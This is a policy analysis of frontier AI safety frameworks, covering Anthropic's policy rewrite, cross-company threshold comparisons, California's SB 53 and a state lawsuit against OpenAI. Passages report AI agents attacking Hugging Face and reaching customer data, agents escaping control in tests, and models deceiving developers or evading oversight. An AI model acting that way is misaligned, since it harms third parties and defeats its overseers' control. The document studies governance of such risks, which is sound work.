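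None of these commitments covers a close race with a careless rival, the case Anthropic uses to justify the rewrite. In such a race, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. If Elm were a month behind and had no classifiers, the ASL-3 plan would be almost the only commitment on bioweapons that a reader could rely on.

GovAI gives Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy qualified support because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but it adds that the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy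 v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

A promise that Anthropic would have dropped in a crisis was worth less than it appeared, and it is useful to know that now. But people may have taken jobs there, or argued against regulation, because they believed the promise, and a correction in 2026 came too late to inform those decisions.

### How Anthropic crossed its own research threshold

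The threshold for automated AI research was the first real test of the new policy. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and uses it three times as efficiently, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. A developer crosses the threshold this way if it gains 81 times in a single year and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

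In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the private version of the report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

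Anthropic had changed the definition of this threshold on 8 July, one week before the date the report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold does not count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace steady. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The timing still shows why an outside reviewer is useful, because when the result is 1.97 and the limit is 2, small choices about wording or measurement can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.

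On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for the sale of its shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time faster progress appears in test results, the research behind it is already over. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted some forecasts for future models, so the public can't check the prediction behind the decision.

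At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This went further than its written plan for the research threshold, which doesn't require a pause. A company can evidently be stricter than its own rules, but customers and competitors can't count on it doing so again. A pause in releases also doesn't necessarily slow research inside the company, which is what this threshold concerns. Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

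### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers know things about their models that an outside committee would take months to learn. They can test a model while it is still in training, see which jailbreaks work and measure how many honest users a classifier blocks. SC 42's national members, by contrast, depend on outside advice.

A bespoke framework can also fit the way a company releases its models. Anthropic's protections rely on classifiers that run on computers it controls. A developer that lets anyone download its model weights cannot rely on classifiers, because users can remove them. It might do better to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider promising for open-weight models. A single list of required safeguards would probably suit one of these developers badly.

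Companies can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while ISO typically revises a standard every five years. Some of Anthropic's revisions fixed faults that readers had found. For example, version 3.1 clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress.

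Frameworks also let companies try out rules before legislators copy them. GovAI says these documents provided a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over quality, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If a law had fixed the interval at three months in 2023, developers might still be running rushed tests.

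Another example is Anthropic's February 2026 goal of finding jailbreaks in its bioweapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A standards committee could hardly have required this method in February, when nobody knew whether it would work, but could require it now if it also works elsewhere.

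### The power to loosen a rule

The three-month interval also illustrates the main objection to bespoke rules, which is that outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer had a good reason to change them. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the time allowed. Its explanation is plausible, and the delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety, but a company that had grown tired of the rule could have given the same explanation.

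On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that a bioweapons attacker was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That may well be true, but the argument would have been more convincing six months earlier, when the company had no launch approaching.

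Anthropic's policy includes some protection against the company weakening its commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a list of what changed. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the policy forbids contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it difficult for the company to weaken its commitments secretly, but they do less to prevent it from doing so openly, because the trust cannot veto changes and the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

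Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more faith in reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It probably works for commitments that job candidates notice, such as publishing a safety framework at all, but few candidates are likely to turn down an offer because of a changed definition of "insider".

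Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic would gain if such laws bound its rivals, so he has an interest in proposing them. Still, Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, has concluded that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every developer's safety case.

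Until that happens, developers could apply stricter rules immediately but delay looser ones until 90 days after publication. The looser rules would also not apply to any model already in final testing. Anthropic now promises only to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect. If the insider risk in May 2025 was as small as Anthropic believed, a waiting period would have caused it little difficulty, since it could have released Claude Opus 4 on time by meeting the old standard or publicly explaining why it could not.

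## How far the developers' frameworks agree

The developers' frameworks agree on which subjects to cover, but much less on how firmly a company should commit itself, and less still on what should make it act. If they agreed more closely, a vendor could treat them as one standard.

### Nine shared elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine common elements:

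| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
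| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Much of this similarity probably comes from the Seoul commitments and from METR itself, which proposed such policies in 2023. The count also leaves out companies that published no framework. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that still had none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misaligned AI, while the Canadian developer Cohere focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

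Two frameworks that cover the same danger can still require action at different points. These are four developers' lower thresholds for biological weapons, in the versions METR quotes:

| Developer | Whom the model helps | How much it has to help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly", with no baseline in the definition |
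| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to "uniquely enable" an attack |

Suppose one company, Cedar, adopts OpenAI's wording and another, Elm, adopts Meta's. Each trains a model that helps a biology graduate far more than any tool available in 2021 could, but no more than a model anyone can already download. Only Cedar's model crosses the threshold, because OpenAI's wording compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Meta's counts only what a model uniquely enables. Every careless release by another company therefore raises Elm's baseline but not Cedar's.

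### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firm and detailed the promises in the same 12 frameworks are. All six authors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation specialising in AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may". Two researchers did the first scoring, each taking different criteria, and two others reviewed all the results.

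The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Identification covers finding dangers. Analysis covers how much risk a company accepts and the thresholds that follow. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
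| Treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%.

The weights within each area are the authors' judgement, and some are debatable. A promise to stop development until safeguards are ready counts for 3.25% of the total (25% × 65% × 20%), less than the 5% (25% × 40% × 50%) for explaining why the company left certain risks out of its framework. Many readers would give the promise more weight. With weights this uncertain, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful, but the gap between either of them and Cohere is too large to dismiss.

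The frameworks score highest on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where 10 of the 12 get at least 50%. They score lowest on dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Nine companies score zero for looking for them before release, and the other three score no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model is 6%. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

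METR recorded whether each framework covers a subject, while SaferAI scored what the company promised to do about it, so a framework can cover a subject and still score low. METR lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the nine companies that cover the timing and frequency of tests, but SaferAI gives all three 0% for frequency because none commits to a regular schedule. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, but SaferAI gives no company more than 50% for such a promise, and gives Google DeepMind 10%. All 12 frameworks have something on accountability, yet seven score zero for internal audit.

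Companies differ even on the scale of harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's dollar figure is at least a hundred times larger. Neither company specifies what probability of such an event it would accept.

### What a company could copy from its rivals

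A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. It could copy Amazon's detailed account of its security measures, G42's risk committee of senior managers, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Nvidia's regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. This is good evidence against any developer's claim that a commitment is impossible, since a competitor has usually already put it in writing.

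Agreement among the frameworks is weaker evidence that a commitment works. A company with less capable models can promise a great deal because it may never have to keep the promise. xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company would also score for having a threshold, even one set far too high.

How developers rank depends on what the assessors examine. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks and put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whose text relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The wider scorecard is more useful to a vendor that wants to know how a developer behaves, while SaferAI's is more useful for knowing what the vendor could hold the developer to.

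SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The authors disclosed this and published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

### Nuclear power, aviation and finance as a measure

The criteria come from a risk-management framework that three of the authors had helped write. The framework adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have had decades to develop them. The authors call the result an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry.

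Aviation has a risk limit of the kind the benchmark calls for. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) cites a limit for catastrophic failures of fewer than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards this limit because they can test parts until they break and have records from millions of flights. Nobody has comparable records of attacks with AI-designed weapons, so a developer that published a probability for one would mostly be guessing, and an exact number might make the guess seem better founded than it is.

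The comparison is much fairer for governance. A company doesn't need a new science of AI to appoint an internal auditor or to give a board committee the power to overrule the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods of risk analysis may still have to be invented. The combined scores, 75% for governance and 39% for analysis, fit this reading.

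Still, a rough statement of acceptable risk is better than none. If Cedar wrote that it would accept at most a 1% chance per year of a given catastrophe, outsiders could dispute the estimate behind it, but they would notice if the limit rose to 3%. A change in what Cedar privately means by "severe" would be harder to notice.

In a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues directly compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with formal standards. These standards included ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI; and a standard for medical devices. The memo mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk is only one part of what that standard covers.

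The formal standards require an organisation to define risk, justify its criteria and connect its test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. The five frameworks mostly skip these steps. A developer reports that a model passed a threshold on a test, but a reader can't tell how much more likely a disaster has become. It is also unclear whether equal levels mean equal danger. Anthropic's old scale had one fourth level for weapons and another fourth level for AI research, but the text didn't show that the two carried the same risk.

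The developers' frameworks include useful details and practices that the standards lack. They name particular dangers, whereas ISO 31000 describes only a process for finding them. Some use a simple first test to decide whether a model needs a more demanding one. OpenAI's framework provides for outsiders to stress-test safeguards, a practice that formal standards rarely mention. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the frameworks with the standards. That seems right, although their comparison is qualitative and doesn't test whether either kind of document prevents harm.

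### Turning threshold wording into a test for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing connection between thresholds and harm. It proposes common floors, each with a minimum trigger and a shared way to measure it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

The developers' frameworks treat cyber risk differently. OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold describes a result, which is enough help with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 discussed one but left it undefined, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

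To compare an ability with a result, the authors convert both into expected harm per year:

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each. That comes to $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, for an extra 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. They repeat this for nine other kinds of attack and estimate how the total would change with the way the developer released the model:

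| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper uses $1 billion as a reference for unacceptable harm, a figure from California law, where it applies to a single incident. On these estimates, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of its level with public access.

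The dollar figures are rough. They start from an estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime damage, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures for each kind of attack were chosen to add up to that total, and the estimates of how well each form of restricted access works have no source. The figures also leave out AI's help to defenders. The figure for public access stays above $1 billion even at the bottom of the range, but the figure for vetted customers depends heavily on guesses.

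The proposed trigger is simpler than the calculation. It uses a simulated company network called TLO, on which a full attack takes 32 steps. A model triggers stronger safeguards if it completes the whole attack at least once. The number of runs, the software around the model and the computing budget must be fixed in advance, because models get further with more computing. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six.

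To guard against a lucky result, the authors require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, it is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so the condition adds nothing. The number of runs matters more. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs and not setting off the trigger. With 60 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

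An auditor could check this part fairly easily by repeating the test. Checking whether restricted access is safe enough would require much more evidence from the company:

- how often its identity checks let in an impostor
- how often users evade its monitoring or get past the model's refusals
- how often criminals take over legitimate accounts or buy access through an intermediary
- how well it protects the model's weights.

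Companies seldom publish such figures, and no regulator can yet demand them for a floor that all developers share.

The two models of April 2026 are a good argument for a common floor. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy required no action because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but a common floor would have required both companies to act.

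However, the floor doesn't follow from the harm estimates. The paper's model estimates that public access to a system that never completes the attack would add $49.9 billion in harm, mostly from simpler crimes such as phishing. That is far above the $1 billion reference, yet the system would not trigger the floor. The floor is better understood as a marker for a jump in ability. The paper also defends it on that ground, so the test could still be justified even if the dollar figures were badly wrong.

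They could not harmonise OpenAI's higher level, Critical, because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent. The three companies therefore had no common wording for the level in question when OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, 18 days after the date on the paper.

### Biology and automated research

For biological weapons, by contrast, the three companies' lower thresholds are fairly close in meaning, since all of them concern help for people without much expertise, but there is no agreed test. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that today's models have not already mastered, that several companies accept and that covers the whole process of an attack, and found none. Sophisticated biological attacks have also been too rare to check estimates against, whereas cybercrime leaves a long record of attempts and losses.

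The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's trials, which measure how much better people plan with a model's help. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margin of error, so the difference between the two results may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues decline to set a floor on this basis and ask for structured estimates from specialists first. The lack of a floor is a serious gap, but setting one on so little evidence would give auditors false confidence.

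Automated AI research needs a different approach because it could speed up every other danger, leaving less time to prepare for each, rather than lead to one particular kind of harm. There are no attacks to count and no past damage to use as a baseline, so the measure is the speed of AI progress.

OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year. These thresholds are similar. A year at double speed produces 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. If "several months" means three, five times the speed produces 15 months' worth, which is also 12 more than usual. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either threshold.

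The proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of the floor.

Anyone with the scores can calculate this floor, but it can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, and it registers progress only after the fact. It is also too lenient. A company that advanced steadily at double speed would cross Anthropic's threshold within a year but would never reach the common floor. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, so the difference already matters. The floor uses the less demanding trigger so that all three companies could accept it, and a floor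 chosen that way will rarely require a company to do more than it has already promised.

### How the frameworks have changed since

All these comparisons describe texts that companies keep revising. The three leading developers have each changed theirs since METR and SaferAI compared them:

| Developer | Version METR and SaferAI used | Changes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Complete rewrite in February 2026; version 3.4 in force since July |
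| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | A second framework in May 2026; rewrite of the first under way in August |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1 in April 2026 |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is dated 20 July 2026, but it quotes Google DeepMind's framework as worded in September 2025 and versions 3.0 and 3.2 of Anthropic's. The Oxford memo is older than that paper.

Anthropic's 34% is therefore a score for an old policy, which the company has since rewritten to remove its promise to pause alone if necessary. Stelling and colleagues had given that promise 50% on a criterion worth 3.25% of the total, so losing it entirely would lower Anthropic's score by only about 1.6 percentage points. The new policy could even score higher overall if its regular risk reports earned enough on other criteria. Readers who care mainly about the promise will learn more from the score on that criterion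 than from the total.

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was still scoring them, and both frameworks became vaguer in places. xAI had committed to external testing of its safeguards, but in its August 2025 version it says only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of what it publishes. Google DeepMind's example of how much AI would have to speed up research had been a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which an auditor can't check. Neither company clearly justified these changes. Anthropic explained its rewrite at length, though GovAI worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

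Google DeepMind's revision also let it take marginal risk into account, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The leading frameworks became more alike on this point only because they became easier to relax.

The law may be having the opposite effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework a year earlier, so the legal requirements probably led it to add back a closely related risk. The Code requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers but lets the company choose where they begin.

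## California's SB 53 and companies' own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, but can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it.

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have set up a regulatory framework for the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 is meant to carry out its recommendations. In a bill analysis, staff of the California Legislature call SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety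 Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### Who has to write a framework

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, so the vendor of the marking tool and the school that uses it have no duties under it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

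Suppose Elm, the developer with 60 employees, trains a frontier model but earns only $300 million a year. Under SB 53, it must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't need a framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers, so Elm would face no fine under SB 53 even if it failed to report an incident.

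Cedar, its larger rival, has more to do:

| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Framework | Write, publish and follow it, and review it at least once a year |
| Changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New frontier models | By the day of release, publish summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
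| Internal use | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incidents | Tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or about following the framework |

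The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a marking tool that placed pupils in the wrong classes, even if it affected every pupil in California.

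SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects. Eight are familiar from the voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, reviews before release, outside assessment, updates, security for model weights, incident response and internal governance. The other two are risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight, and the company's use of standards that others wrote.

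### The clause on shared standards

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but it names no particular standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and the NIST framework is an obvious national candidate. The law doesn't define industry consensus, though the nine elements METR found in developers' frameworks would be a reasonable place to start.

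The clause requires a description, so a company can comply without adopting any standard. Cedar could write either of these sentences:

- "Every year we will carry out the internal audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires."
- "Our approach is informed by leading international standards."

Both sentences would probably satisfy the clause if Cedar added a little explanation. If Cedar writes the first and skips an audit, it has failed to follow its own framework and the Attorney General can seek a fine, whereas a private certifier could only have withdrawn a certificate. If Cedar writes the second, the Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce.

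SB 53 lets a company turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty, but gives it little reason to do so. Without mandating any standard, California could ask each developer to list the main standards in the field, state which parts it follows and explain why it rejects the rest. A vendor choosing between two developers could then compare their answers line by line. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a similar document for controls, called the statement of applicability.

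For now, the vendor gets ten common headings with whatever each company chose to write under them. This helps somewhat with consistency but falls short of the "standardized" reporting that the legislature called for in the bill's opening findings.

### When a company weakens a safeguard

Suppose Cedar's framework promises that classifiers will screen every conversation about biology. Screening costs $3 million a month. Cedar decides to screen only one conversation in five, which saves $2.4 million a month. Whether this is lawful depends mostly on what Cedar writes down:

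| What Cedar does | Is it lawful? | What the state can see |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the framework, then publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Yes | The new text and the reasons |
| Changes the framework and publishes the new text without reasons | No | The new text, and that the reasons are missing |
| Cuts the screening but leaves the framework alone | No | Probably nothing, unless an employee comes forward or something goes wrong |
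| Cuts the screening and still advertises that it screens everything | No, on two counts | The advertisement, but not that it is false |
| Cuts the screening under a framework that promised only "appropriate" checks | Probably | Nothing |

Cedar could easily weaken the rule lawfully, because nobody has to approve the change and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. "Screening everything cost too much" might be enough. The 30-day deadline for publishing the change also appears to run from when the change is made. If so, the weaker rule could operate for almost a month before anyone outside Cedar knew.

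Still, the duty to publish reasons is useful. It gives customers, reporters and Cedar's own staff a dated document they can quote later, and a company that expects to defend a change in public may think harder before making it.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether a continuing breach of a company's framework is one violation or a new violation each day, so the maximum fine is uncertain. If Cedar quietly cut the screening for six months, it would save $14.4 million. The maximum fine would be $1 million, about 7% of the savings, if that were one violation, or about $180 million if each day counted separately. Until a court decides, a company can't tell which limit applies.

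### What reaches the state

SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. They depend mainly on what companies publish or send them, and on reports from employees and the public. A company may redact its published documents to protect interests such as trade secrets and security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, which should help an investigator who later obtains a subpoena.

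Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names. The marking tool's vendor could learn from the summary that a frontier model had deceived its developer, but not whether its own product was built on that model.

Employees may be a better source of information than the reports, because they can reveal what a company has left out of them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

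Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protection. The final text does leave a gap for employees whose job isn't to manage these risks. If a billing engineer at Cedar noticed that the classifiers were off, California's general whistleblower law would still protect her for reporting a violation. But if Cedar had lawfully changed its framework first and she thought the result was dangerous, SB 53 would not protect her because of her job, and the general law would not because it protects reports of broken laws. She might well stay silent, and without her report the state would learn very little.

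### The case against OpenAI

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was the first large test of the incident rules. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers:

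- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour.

A break-in at another company can be alarming without fitting any of these. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway.

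On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, but the case does not appear to rely on SB 53. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The suit does not seek the fines set by SB 53 itself. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

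California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Some of these allegations sound like breaches of SB 53, but the older laws probably offer more useful remedies. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks a comparatively small fine of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, though the number of violations could be large.

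An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state learned of the larger number by investigating, and it accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a company's reports about itself are a weak basis for oversight, and California needs a right to see the underlying records.

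OpenAI itself has asked for a broader law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise confidential information. This would fix the main fault in the incident rules because it would cover a model's conduct before any death, injury or catastrophe occurred. According to Pho, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower bill.

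### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

On this view, SB 53 penalizes careful companies because the more a company promises, the more promises it can break. Cedar risks a fine if it commits to screening every conversation and misses some, while a rival that commits to "appropriate" checks can do almost anything. Companies would therefore gradually remove the substance from their frameworks.

A dispute in February 2026 gives the objection some support. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had not applied them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only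 for a model that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies.

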